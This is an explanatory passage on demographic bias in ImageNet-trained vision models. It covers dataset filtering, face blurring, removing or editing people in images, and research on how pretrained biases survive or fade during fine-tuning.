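For *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang and colleagues had 12 graduate students review the names of the 2,832 synsets in the person subtree. The students marked a name as unsafe if it was offensive, such as a slur, or sensitive, such as a label for someone's religion or sexual orientation. When in doubt, they were to choose "unsafe". They marked 1,593 synsets as unsafe, which held 600,040 images.

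The team then scored the other 1,239 synsets for *imageability*, a measure from psychology of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated each synset from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy), and the team averaged the ratings. "Rock star" scored 4.86, "cashier" 4.20, "bookworm" 3.77 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The median was 2.60. Only 158 synsets, with 133,697 images, reached the team's cut-off of 4.

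A word can be easy to imagine but hard to recognise in a photograph. "Daughter" scored 5.0, though nothing in a picture of a woman shows that she is someone's daughter. Workers also gave low scores to unfamiliar words. "Cotter", meaning a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

Yang and colleagues wondered whether categories with low imageability scores might be easy for a model to learn because their photographs are so stereotyped. They trained a network from scratch on 143 of the safe synsets. It correctly classified 63.8% of test images in the categories that scored at least 4 and 53.0% in the rest, so low-scoring categories were usually harder. "Ancient", which contains pictures of artefacts, was an exception, because it scored only 2.5 but the network recognised 89% of its images.

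Filtering removes whole categories but does not change who appears in the rest. The 6.2% average for dark skin, for example, comes only from categories that passed both filters.

Filtering also left ImageNet-1k unchanged. Its three categories of people passed easily, with imageability scores of 5.0 for bridegroom and scuba diver and 4.6 for ballplayer. Removing the other categories therefore cannot have changed the bias of the usual ImageNet-pretrained models. It could affect models pretrained on the full ImageNet, but Yang and colleagues did not train one on each version.

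### The proposed balancing tool

The same team designed a web tool to change who appears within a category. A user would choose a category, one attribute (gender, skin colour or age) and a target, such as equal numbers of women and men. The tool would then leave out enough images of the larger group to meet the target.

Suppose a category has 80 images of men and 20 of women, and a user asks for equal numbers. If the tool returned all 20 women and 20 of the men, anyone who compared the result with the full category would know that the team had labelled the 60 missing people male. Yang and colleagues wanted to keep such labels private, so the tool would return only 90% of the smaller group, or 18 women, along with 18 men. The 64 missing images would then include two women, so a person's absence would no longer prove that the team had labelled them male.

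This protects people only slightly, since a guess of "male" would still be right for 62 of the 64 missing images. A request must also include at least two groups, so nobody could ask for the women alone, and each group must have at least 10 images.

The user chose the target. Sharlach (2020) gives the example of "programmer" in *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, an article for Princeton University. About 90% of the images may show men, although about 20% of US programmers are women. From 100 such images, a user would get 9 women and 36 men to match the workforce, or 9 of each for equal numbers.

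Balancing by skin colour could remove even more images. If 60 of a category's 1,000 images had the label "dark", the tool would keep 54 of them, along with 54 labelled "medium" and 54 labelled "light", for a total of 162. Yang and colleagues estimated that they could balance 131 categories by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age. For age, the tool would leave out children and balance three groups of adults.

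The tool would balance only one attribute at a time, because balancing two would leave too few images. In a set with equal numbers of women and men, the women could therefore still tend to be younger than the men, as they do in the person subtree. Users also could not check whether a model made more errors for one group, because they would not have the labels for individual images.

Yang and colleagues do not seem to have released the tool. In September 2019, they wrote that they were building it and planned to release it. In February 2020, Sharlach reported that the work was still under way. In their March 2021 update, the maintainers announced the filtering and the release of face locations but did not mention balancing. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues' project page linked to the paper and a blog post, but not to any tool.

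Even a working version would not have affected people who appear incidentally in ImageNet-1k, such as an angler in a photograph of a tench, because it was meant to balance only the categories that describe people.

### Why equal numbers may not be enough

An experiment on other datasets suggests that balancing may remove less bias than it seems to. When Wang and colleagues balanced the objects in COCO by gender, a second program could still often guess a person's gender from the model's outputs. They repeated the test on imSitu, which was easier to balance because each picture is labelled with only one activity.

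The original imSitu data had 14,199 pictures of men and 10,102 of women. The balanced version had 7,342 of each, with every activity about equally common for both. The correct labels then gave away little about gender, but the model's outputs gave away almost as much as before:

| imSitu training data | Gender guessed correctly from the labels | Gender guessed correctly from the model's outputs |
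|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| Balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% |

A model's mistakes can affect how much its outputs reveal, so Wang and colleagues also made a fairer comparison. They randomly changed correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the model, then tested how well the second program could guess gender from them. The difference between the two kinds of guess is their measure of amplification:

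Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

Here λ_M(a) is the percentage of correct guesses from the outputs of a model with accuracy a, and λ_D(a) is the percentage from labels of the same accuracy. Δ rose from 20.5 percentage points before balancing to 21.6 after for imSitu, and from 9.9 to 10.4 for COCO.

Balancing the labels does not correct imbalances in anything unlabeled. Suppose ImageNet's tench photographs showed equal numbers of men and women, but most of the men stood in boats and most of the women stood on the bank. A network could still learn features that separate the two groups.

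Wang and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning data, so the experiment does not show what would happen if ImageNet were balanced. Balancing the fine-tuning data removed 73% of the COCO pictures, which made the model less accurate.

### Blurring faces

To study face obfuscation, Yang and colleagues found faces in 17% of ImageNet-1k's images and made two altered copies of the dataset, one with the faces blurred and one with a grey patch over each face. They trained 15 networks on each copy and on the original, repeated each run three times, and tested every network on the same kind of images it was trained on.

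The networks' top guess was right for an average of 70.0% of the original images, 69.4% of the blurred ones and 69.1% of those with grey patches. Accuracy fell more for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. Blurring reduced how often the correct answer was among a network's top five guesses by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas and 8.7 points for masks.

Accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although photographs in both categories rarely contain a human face. The two breeds look so alike that the networks had little basis for telling them apart, and those trained on blurred images happened to choose "husky" more often. Anyone comparing bias category by category could mistake a shift like this for an effect of the people in the photographs.

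The researchers then fine-tuned the networks for four other tasks. The scores below are accuracy for the first two tasks and average precision for the other two.

| Task | Network | Original | Blurred | Grey patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Recognising scenes (SUN) | ResNet-18 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Finding objects (PASCAL VOC) | ResNet-50 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
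| Describing faces (CelebA) | ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

Pretraining on blurred images lowered AlexNet's score on faces from 55.5 to 50.7 but raised ResNet-50's from 42.8 to 50.9. Still, networks that had hardly seen a clear face in pretraining usually learned to describe faces about as well as the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks may learn only simple, general features in pretraining and learn about faces during fine-tuning.

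None of these results measure demographic bias. The study was about privacy, and it treats the imbalance between groups as a separate problem. Two models can be equally accurate but differ in bias. Suppose each makes 80 mistakes on 800 photographs from the allergy clinic, 40 of which show dark skin. One model might make 76 mistakes on light skin and 4 on dark skin, an error rate of 10% for both groups. The other might make 60 and 20, which is about 8% for light skin and 50% for dark skin.

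Blurring faces may also fail to hide gender from a model, since hair, clothes and bodies stay visible. When Wang and colleagues blacked out the faces in COCO, the accuracy of guessing gender from the model's outputs fell only from 70.5% to 69.5%. Covering the whole person with a black box lowered it to 64.0%, but also hid many of the objects the model was supposed to recognise.

### Removing people

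Researchers have also pretrained networks on photographs without people. To build the PASS dataset, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) started with a public collection of 100 million Flickr images and kept those with a suitable licence. They used software to remove images with people, allowed at most 80 images from each photographer, and had paid workers check what was left. PASS has about 1.44 million images and no labels, so it suits only methods that learn without labels.

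PASS differs from ImageNet-1k in many ways besides the absence of people. For a closer comparison, the researchers also removed the images with people from ImageNet-1k itself. They trained networks on each dataset with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, and tested them on other tasks:

| Task | Adaptation | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k without people | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising scenes (Places205) | New final layer | 50.1 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
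| Recognising plants (Herbarium 2019) | New final layer | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Finding people (COCO) | Fine-tuning | 55.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Mapping the surface of people's bodies (COCO) | Fine-tuning | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.9 |

Asano and colleagues conclude that removing people from the pretraining images has almost no effect on later tasks, even those that involve people. But when a network pretrained with category labels was given a new final layer to recognise scenes, removing people lowered its accuracy from 51.5% to 40.0%. The drop may be due to the loss of other content rather than the absence of people. Removing people took out at least 17% of the photographs, and probably many of the rooms, streets and sports grounds that would help a network recognise scenes.

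A network trained on photographs without people cannot have learned from them to associate men with fish. It would be useful to run the gender–career association test on networks trained on ImageNet-1k with and without people. If both gave the same result, the people in ImageNet would be an unlikely cause of that result. The main results in *PASS* compare only task performance, so they don't show whether the two networks would differ on this test.

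Removing people from pretraining would not stop a model from picking up gender later. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, covered each person in COCO's images with a rectangle and trained a network to tell whether the hidden person was a man or a woman. Given one image of each, the network would tell which was which 70.8% of the time, against 50% by chance. The rectangle still showed the person's size and position, which helped, but a simple classifier that used only an image's average red, green and blue values also reached 58.0%. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many images of men show grassy sports fields, while many images of women are close-ups of people with lighter skin.

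Features that respond to grass and skin-like colours are useful for many tasks, and a network could learn them from photographs without people. If the fine-tuning data then linked gender to a label, the network could use those features as a shortcut. Meister and colleagues stress that such cues do not necessarily lead to unequal errors.

PASS has other biases. Most of its images with known locations come from Western countries and Japan, and Asano and colleagues warn that treating it as unbiased could lead to false claims of fairness.

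### Changing people's apparent gender

Brinkmann and colleagues ran the most direct test of ImageNet's gender balance by editing the photographs instead of removing them. Software wrote a caption for each image, such as "a man holding a fish", and the researchers swapped the gendered words. Another program located the man in the picture, and the image generator Stable Diffusion painted a woman in his place. The rest of the picture stayed the same, so the new image weakened the link between men and fish. The researchers made 159,393 such images from the 1.28 million in ImageNet-1k's training set.

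They took three pretrained vision transformers and trained each for one more pass on the edited images alone. They then trained two of the three designs from scratch, once on ImageNet-1k and once on ImageNet-1k plus the edited images. The table gives effect sizes on the gender–career test, where 0 means no difference between men and women.

| Model | Use of the edited images | Effect size without them | Effect size with them |
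|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | One extra pass | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| ViT-MoCo | One extra pass | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| ViT-MAE | One extra pass | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ViT-MoCo | Training from scratch | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| ViT-MAE | Training from scratch | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The association fell clearly in two of the five comparisons, barely changed in one and rose slightly in two. It did not disappear in any. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the edited images can reduce bias but the effect depends on the model, perhaps because the training methods use the images differently.

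ViT-MoCo's results are the easiest to interpret because it had passed the check with flowers and insects, with an effect size of 1.68. BEiT and ViT-MAE had failed that check, which makes their other association scores doubtful. When ViT-MoCo was trained from scratch with the edited images, its gender–career effect fell by 17%, and its features became no less useful for recognising objects. ViT-MAE's accuracy on an object recognition test, however, fell from 82.9% to 71.2%.

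The 17% drop is some evidence that the people in the photographs contribute to the association. But the researchers give only one result for each version, so it is unclear how much the score would vary between identical training runs. The edited version also had 12% more images, which could have affected the score.

The editing may have left much of the imbalance in place, so the small drop doesn't show that the remaining 83% has another cause. Suppose a category has 90 images of men and 10 of women. Adding an edited copy of every image would give 100 of each. If the software edited only half of them, the category would have 95 images of men and 55 of women, which is still 63% male. The method also depends on captions. If the software captioned a photograph "a large fish on a boat" and left out the man behind the fish, there would be no gendered word to swap.

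The test covers only associations with apparent gender in the features. It does not show whether the edited images would make a fine-tuned model's errors more equal, or whether similar edits to age or skin colour would have any effect.

### What ImageNet distributes now

The maintainers stopped offering the full ImageNet for download in January 2019 while they worked on the person subtree, but kept the 1,000-category subset available. They have since removed 2,702 synsets of people from the full version, according to ImageNet (2021). That is 28 more than the published filtering results imply, and they did not explain the difference in the announcement. They did confirm that the 1,000 categories stayed the same.

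In August 2026, ImageNet's download page directed users to Kaggle, a data-sharing site, for ImageNet-1k. The page listed 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Researchers could request the full dataset if they agreed to use it only for non-commercial research and education. The page did not offer a demographically balanced version of either dataset.

It is unclear whether the official ImageNet-1k still shows people's faces. The maintainers built a blurred version and released the positions of the faces so that researchers can do the blurring themselves. In 2021, they told a reporter that they planned to replace the original with the blurred version, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*. The download page does not indicate whether they did.

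Replacing the photographs would not change models already trained on them. A developer who downloads older weights gets whatever the network learned from the original images, including any association between men and fish.

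## Why fine-tuning can leave a pretrained bias in place

In 2022, Salman and colleagues showed that a pretrained model's bias can persist after developers fine-tune the model for another task, even if the photographs used for fine-tuning contain no trace of the bias. They called this problem *bias transfer* and explained it with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### A weight that never changes

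Suppose a model has to tell fish from dogs and receives only two numbers for each picture. The object cue is 1 for a fish and −1 for a dog. The person cue is 1 for a man, −1 for a woman and 0 if nobody is there. The model multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability:

P(fish) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the model's pretraining pictures, men usually appeared with fish and women with dogs, so pretraining gave it an object weight of 2.0 and a person weight of 1.5. A man in the picture therefore multiplies the odds of "fish" by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and a woman divides them by 4.5.

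A developer now fine-tunes the model with the logistic loss, the two-category version of the loss used in pretraining. Each picture changes the weights by

Δw = −η (σ(w · x) − y) x

where η is the step size, x is the pair of cues, and y is 1 for a fish and 0 for a dog. The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error, so the change is always a multiple of the picture's own cues.

If none of the new pictures shows a person, the person cue is always 0, so the error times the cue is also 0 and the person weight stays at 1.5, even after a million steps. The object weight will grow, because the model gives a fish only an 88% probability of being a fish and training raises that probability. The person weight will still affect the result as soon as someone gives the model a picture with a person in it.

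The outcome is different if the developer uses four balanced pictures:

| Picture | Score | P(fish) | Error | Error × person cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish with man | 3.5 | 97.1% | −0.029 | −0.029 |
| Fish with woman | 0.5 | 62.2% | −0.378 | 0.378 |
| Dog with man | −0.5 | 37.8% | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Dog with woman | −3.5 | 2.9% | 0.029 | −0.029 |

The gradient for the person weight is the average of the last column, about 0.17. Training moves the weight in the opposite direction, so with a step size of 1, the first step reduces it from 1.5 to 1.33.

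The model classifies all four pictures correctly before any fine-tuning, so its accuracy on them would not reveal the bias. A murky picture of a fish, with an object cue of only 0.5, does reveal it:

| Fine-tuning | Object weight | Person weight | P(fish), murky fish with man | P(fish), murky fish with woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | 92% | 38% |
| 100 steps without people | 4.7 | 1.5 | 98% | 70% |
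| 100 steps on balanced pictures | 4.7 | 0.14 | 93% | 90% |

Fine-tuning on images without people reduced the gap between men and women, but only because the object weight grew, and the person weight did not change.

Salman and colleagues make the argument for a model with any number of inputs. Fine-tuning can change the weights only in directions that are combinations of the new pictures, so if there are fewer pictures than inputs, the weights cannot change in some directions. A particular bias may or may not lie in one of those directions.

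### What is different in a deep network

A developer normally throws away the old final layer, and any biased weights in it go too. A bias can then survive only in the features. Suppose a network computes a single feature, 2.0 times the object cue plus 1.5 times the person cue. In fixed-feature transfer, the developer fits one new weight, c, which gives a score of

c (2.0 x_object + 1.5 x_person)

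The person counts for 75% as much as the object whatever the value of c, even if the pictures are perfectly balanced. But a real network has hundreds of features, and if another one responds only to the person, the new layer can use it to cancel the person's effect. Fixed-feature transfer can therefore remove a bias only if the features keep the relevant and irrelevant cues sufficiently separate. *SWiFT* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing bias, also distinguishes features that mix useful and harmful cues from a final layer that puts too much weight on the harmful ones.

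Full fine-tuning can change the features themselves. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out what happens in a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps between them. If B is the first layer and v the second, the score is v · Bx, and with the logistic loss the gradient for B is

(σ(v · Bx) − y) v xᵀ

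This is again a multiple of the picture x. The features of an input at right angles to all the new pictures therefore never change. Its score can change, though, because v changes. (Kumar and colleagues used a squared-error loss, which leads to the same conclusion.)

Most real networks have nonlinear steps and many more layers than the two-cue model, and they use the same early weights to detect different things. A filter that helps detect the edge of a fin may also help detect the edge of a hand, so training on pictures without people can change how the network responds to people. Developers also often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, including weights that aren't used for the new pictures. The two-cue model explains why a bias could survive fine-tuning, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

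### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues began with a bias they could control. They pasted a small yellow square onto some of the photographs in ImageNet-1k's 118 dog categories, left the labels unchanged, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted this network, and another trained on the ordinary ImageNet-1k, to other tasks using pictures without squares.

To measure the bias, they took test pictures that a network classified correctly, added the square, and counted how many it now got wrong:

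P(C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y)

Here C is the network's answer and T(x) is the picture with the square added.

After fixed-feature transfer, the square caused more errors in networks pretrained on the altered ImageNet than in those pretrained on the unaltered version, across a range of new tasks. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Pasting the square onto more of the dog images made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but the adapted networks showed no such trend. If the same is true for images of people, the size of a gender skew in ImageNet may be a poor guide to how much bias remains in a finished product.

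The researchers also tried to remove the bias by adding squares at random to images in every category of the new data, much like the four balanced pictures of fish and dogs. This worked with full fine-tuning, but some of the bias remained with fixed-feature transfer, which would happen if the features mixed the square with other cues.

The results for full fine-tuning depend on the network. Salman and colleagues repeated the basic test with other common network designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The bias again survived fixed-feature transfer, but after full fine-tuning, all the other designs seemed less affected by the square than ResNet-18, the network used for the paper's main results.

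### Links between dogs and people, and between age and gender

A yellow square is far simpler than a person, so the researchers next used natural photographs. They trained one network to tell cats from dogs on COCO pictures in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats, and a second network on pictures without people. They then adapted both networks using 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none of which showed a person.

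The first network still tended to label pictures containing people as "dog" after both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning. The two-cue model predicts this when the person cue is always 0. The network trained without people was also slightly sensitive to them, even before adaptation. Salman and colleagues suspect that it was responding to other objects that often appear with people.

The third experiment is the closest to a demographic test. The task was to classify faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as young or old. One network learned from a skewed set of 10,000 faces, and another from a set with 2,500 faces in each group. The researchers then adapted both to three new sets, also of 10,000 faces each:

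| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, skewed | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Pretraining, balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| New data, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| New data, 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| New data, half women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Gender did not predict age in any of the new datasets, but the network pretrained on skewed data remained more sensitive to gender than the other network in every case. It still tended to classify men as old and women as young after fixed-feature transfer, and according to the appendix, the association also persisted after full fine-tuning. One chart is described in the main text as showing the dataset with equal numbers of women and men, but in the appendix as showing the one with 80% women. The appendix's separate results for equal numbers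 show the same pattern.

In the set with only women, the person cue is always −1, whereas in the pictures without people it is 0. Suppose the two-cue model now has to recognise old faces, with the same starting weights and an adjustable offset that starts at 0. At first, being a woman lowers a face's score by 1.5. Training on women can correct this equally well by reducing the person weight or by raising the offset, so it does half of each, and both move towards 0.75. Women's scores are then right on average, since −0.75 + 0.75 = 0, but men's scores are still too high by 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, as before. Fine-tuning on one group can therefore correct that group's scores without reducing the other group's errors.

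These experiments show that a link between gender and a label can survive adaptation, but not that ImageNet contains a link strong enough to survive. The researchers created the skew themselves, and the CelebA networks had the same task before and after adaptation.

### Tennis balls and chain-link fences

Salman and colleagues also looked for biases already in ImageNet. They chose visual features that seemed to go with a category and were easy to paste onto other pictures. Adding a round yellow shape made an ordinary ImageNet network more likely to label a picture "tennis ball", and adding a chain-like pattern made "chain-link fence" more likely.

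They then adapted an ImageNet network to CIFAR-10, which has no category for either object. After both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning, pasting the yellow shape or the chain pattern onto the test pictures shifted the network's predictions heavily towards particular CIFAR-10 categories. The predictions of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were spread almost evenly over the ten categories, as they should have been.

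A feature for tennis balls can favour a category even in a dataset without tennis balls, probably because the new final layer starts with random weights. If the fine-tuning pictures rarely activate the feature, training does little to correct the weights applied to it, and a pasted yellow circle can then raise or lower some category's score by a large amount.

The chain pattern had similar effects in datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow shape in datasets of aircraft, birds and scenes. A third test, with a pasted hat, also affected CIFAR-10 networks. None of these biases is demographic, and even the hat test did not compare groups of people. The networks trained from scratch also lacked everything else a network learns from ImageNet, so a stricter comparison would use a network pretrained on ImageNet without its tennis ball images.

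In 2025, *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* reported another natural case, position bias, which means relying on where something is in the picture. Networks learn some of it from ImageNet and carry it into later tasks, although transfer learning slightly reduced it overall. This is not a demographic bias either.

### Which layers change

Few associations with people would be likely to survive if fine-tuning completely rewrote a network's later layers, because those layers hold the more specialised features. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with the same network after full fine-tuning on 50,000 pictures. Their similarity score is 1 when two layers represent a set of pictures in the same way, up to rotation and scale, and close to 0 when they have little in common.

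| Part of the network | Similarity after fine-tuning on chest X-rays | Similarity after fine-tuning on clip art |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Block 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Block 2 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Block 3 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Block 4 (last) | 0.05 | 0.50 |

When the network was fine-tuned on chest X-rays, the later layers changed most, and the last block ended up with almost nothing in common with its original version. With clip art, the last block changed least. Clip art shows everyday objects, as ImageNet does, so the network could probably reuse more of its specialised features. A bias in those features may therefore be more likely to survive fine-tuning on a task that resembles ImageNet than on a radiology task.

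Neyshabur and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved from their starting point during training. On clip art, the fine-tuned network moved about a quarter as far as one trained from scratch (5,668 against 23,249). On X-rays, it moved slightly further (4,984 against 4,174). The researchers also blended the weights of two separately fine-tuned copies of the pretrained network. The blend worked about as well as either copy, while blends of two networks trained from scratch did much worse. Starting from the same pretrained weights seems to lead fine-tuning to similar solutions.

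Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether such closely related networks also rely on the same cues. They added a small box to 60% of a set of CIFAR-10 training pictures, and the box's position indicated the correct category. They trained a ResNet-18 on this set, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 10. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the category the box indicates.

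| Test pictures | Full fine-tuning, medium step size | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| Box in the right place | 98.4 | 95.1 |
| Box in a random place | 23.6 | 36.3 |
| Box kept, picture swapped for another | 83.4 | 57.1 |

The fully fine-tuned network did well on ordinary pictures, so a developer who tested it only on those would see nothing wrong. But when a box was in the wrong place, the network usually based its answer on the box. Fine-tuning with much larger steps removed this reliance, but Lubana and colleagues warn that such steps are also likely to damage the useful features, which defeats the purpose of pretraining.

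These results support the linear argument, but the features of a deep network change more than the argument implies. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 17 kinds of animal and measured how much its features changed for familiar varieties, such as black bears, and unfamiliar ones, such as polar bears. The average change was 0.0188 for the familiar animals and 0.0167 for the unfamiliar ones. The features of the unfamiliar animals changed less, as the theory predicts, but still 89% as much. Black bears and polar bears have a lot in common, though, so a network fine-tuned on pictures without people might change less in how it responds to people.

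Changing the features can also make a model less accurate on pictures unlike the fine-tuning data. Across ten tests on such pictures, Kumar and colleagues found an average accuracy of 59.3% for full fine-tuning and 66.2% for retraining only the last layer. On pictures like the fine-tuning data, full fine-tuning did better, with 85.1% against 82.9%. For the allergy clinic, full fine-tuning might therefore weaken a bias in the features but also make the model worse for patients unlike those in its 800 photographs. Training the last layer first and then the whole network gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of picture, with 85.7% on those like the fine-tuning data and 68.9% on the others. It also changed the features far less than full fine-tuning did, which could help to preserve any bias in them.

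### When retraining the last layer is enough

Retraining only the final layer on balanced data can reduce a bias without changing the network's features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men, and the network's accuracy for its worst group was 46.9%. They then kept the features and trained a new final layer on data with equal numbers of blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

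The features must have described hair colour well enough for a new layer to use it without relying so heavily on gender. Both this result and Salman and colleagues' apparently conflicting result for age can be true, because a bias can shrink a great deal without disappearing. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how far the errors fell, whereas Salman and colleagues checked whether any extra sensitivity to gender remained. The bias also had a different source, since the network in the hair-colour study could have learned it from the CelebA pictures used in fine-tuning.

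Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group, but that the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Comparisons with and without ImageNet

If ImageNet regularly passed on a strong demographic bias, models that start from ImageNet-pretrained weights should tend to have larger gaps between groups than models trained from scratch. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) made this comparison in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, using seven datasets, six of them with demographic groups. One was Fitz17k, a set of skin-condition photographs, which they divided into lighter and darker skin.

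ImageNet weights generally raised overall accuracy, especially on small datasets such as Fitz17k. They did not consistently widen or narrow the gaps between groups, and the worst-off group often benefited from the higher accuracy. This is a reason for the allergy clinic to keep using pretrained weights, as long as it checks the results for each group.

The comparison cannot rule out bias transfer, because better general features could reduce errors for a group while an inherited association adds some back. *From Global to Local* (2025) instead compared many caption-trained CLIP models. It found that a pretrained model's relative advantage on one demographic group did not always carry over to later tasks. It argues that this is because different CLIP models converge on the same features when developers adapt them to the same language model. Ordinary image classifiers are not adapted to a language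 model, so the explanation may not apply to them.

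## When the fine-tuning data outweighs the pretrained bias

A pretrained bias can survive fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data can also weaken it until it makes no measurable difference. Wang and Russakovsky studied when each happens by deliberately biasing some networks during pretraining, then varying the amount and make-up of the fine-tuning data.

### A network pretrained to recognise gender

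They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to sort the celebrity faces in CelebA into men and women, which should make its features focus far more on gender than an ordinary ImageNet network's do. For comparison, they trained three more networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 faces to recognise 11 other attributes, one at a time.

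For each attribute, they compared the gender network's false positive rate difference with the largest one among the three comparison networks. The gender network was no more biased on seven of the 11 attributes, but it was more biased on the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags).

The comparison could have missed a small inherited bias. The largest of three noisy results tends to be too high, and the comparison networks may themselves have learned some links with gender from CelebA.

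### Three conditions for inheriting a correlation

Wang and Russakovsky found that a network was more likely to inherit the bias when the new label correlated strongly with gender, when that label was hard to see, and when the fine-tuning dataset was small.

They measured the correlation by the share of women among the people with an attribute:

N(women with the attribute) / [N(women with the attribute) + N(men with the attribute)]

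With equal numbers of women and men in the dataset, 50% means no correlation. In the allergy clinic's gender-skewed photographs, the figure is 80%.

Researchers measured how hard an attribute is to see by training a network on pictures in which the attribute and gender always went together, so that it could learn from either. They then tested it on pictures with every combination of the two to see which it had learned better. By this measure, glasses are easier to learn than gender, while a slightly open mouth is harder.

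The researchers tested these two conditions, correlation and difficulty, with a regression on 22 results that included each attribute once at its natural correlation and once at 80%. The coefficient was 2.19 for correlation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for difficulty (0.27 to 2.34). Both seem to matter, but the intervals are too wide to tell which matters more.

To test the effect of the amount of data, they fine-tuned networks on sets of images that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192, and then on all 130,000 or so. The gender network and the comparison network became equally biased at about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for eyebags, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender. The clinic's 800 photographs would be enough for a label like earrings but not for one like eyebags, and a faint skin reaction is probably more like eyebags.

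More fine-tuning data did not always reduce the inherited bias. In another test, Wang and Russakovsky pretrained one network to recognise gender and another to recognise outdoor parks, then fine-tuned both on the half of COCO in which objects gave the strongest clues to a person's gender. The difference in bias between the two networks was larger with 10,000 images than with 1,000. They suspect the data were so skewed that continuing to use gender as a shortcut helped the gender-pretrained network. In that case, extra images would help only if enough of them contradicted the shortcut.

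### Changing the correlation in the new data

Wang and Russakovsky next tried to reduce the bias of five common starting points: random weights, standard ImageNet weights, two networks trained without labels (MoCo and SimCLR) and one trained on scenes. They built a test set in which only 20% of the people with eyebags were women. They then varied that share in the fine-tuning data, either by swapping pictures while keeping the total at 1,024, or by keeping the same pictures and giving some of them more weight in training.

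The table shows the results for MoCo. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random face with eyebags than to a random face without them, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. A negative difference in false positive rate (FPR difference) means that the network wrongly detects eyebags more often in men than in women.

| Women's share of training faces with eyebags | AUC, new pictures | FPR difference, new pictures | AUC, reweighted | FPR difference, reweighted |
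|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A shift from 20% to 30% cut the gap from 46 percentage points to 27 without lowering the AUC. A shift to 40% nearly closed the gap but lowered the AUC slightly. Some of that drop comes from the test set, in which most people with eyebags are still men, so a network that stops using gender loses a useful clue. It would lose nothing if gender and eyebags were uncorrelated in the test set.

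Reweighting reduced the bias less, but it requires no new pictures. To move its photographs from 80% to 70%, the clinic would multiply the loss by 1.5 for the 80 men with a reaction and the 80 women without one, and by 0.875 for everyone else. The 80 men with a reaction would then count as 120, but the network would still train on only 80 different men, which may be why new pictures work better.

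The fine-tuning pictures linked eyebags to men, and much of the original gap may have come from them, so these results do not prove that better fine-tuning data erased a bias from ImageNet. Less skewed pictures reduce the total bias, whatever its source, and that may be all that matters to a developer.

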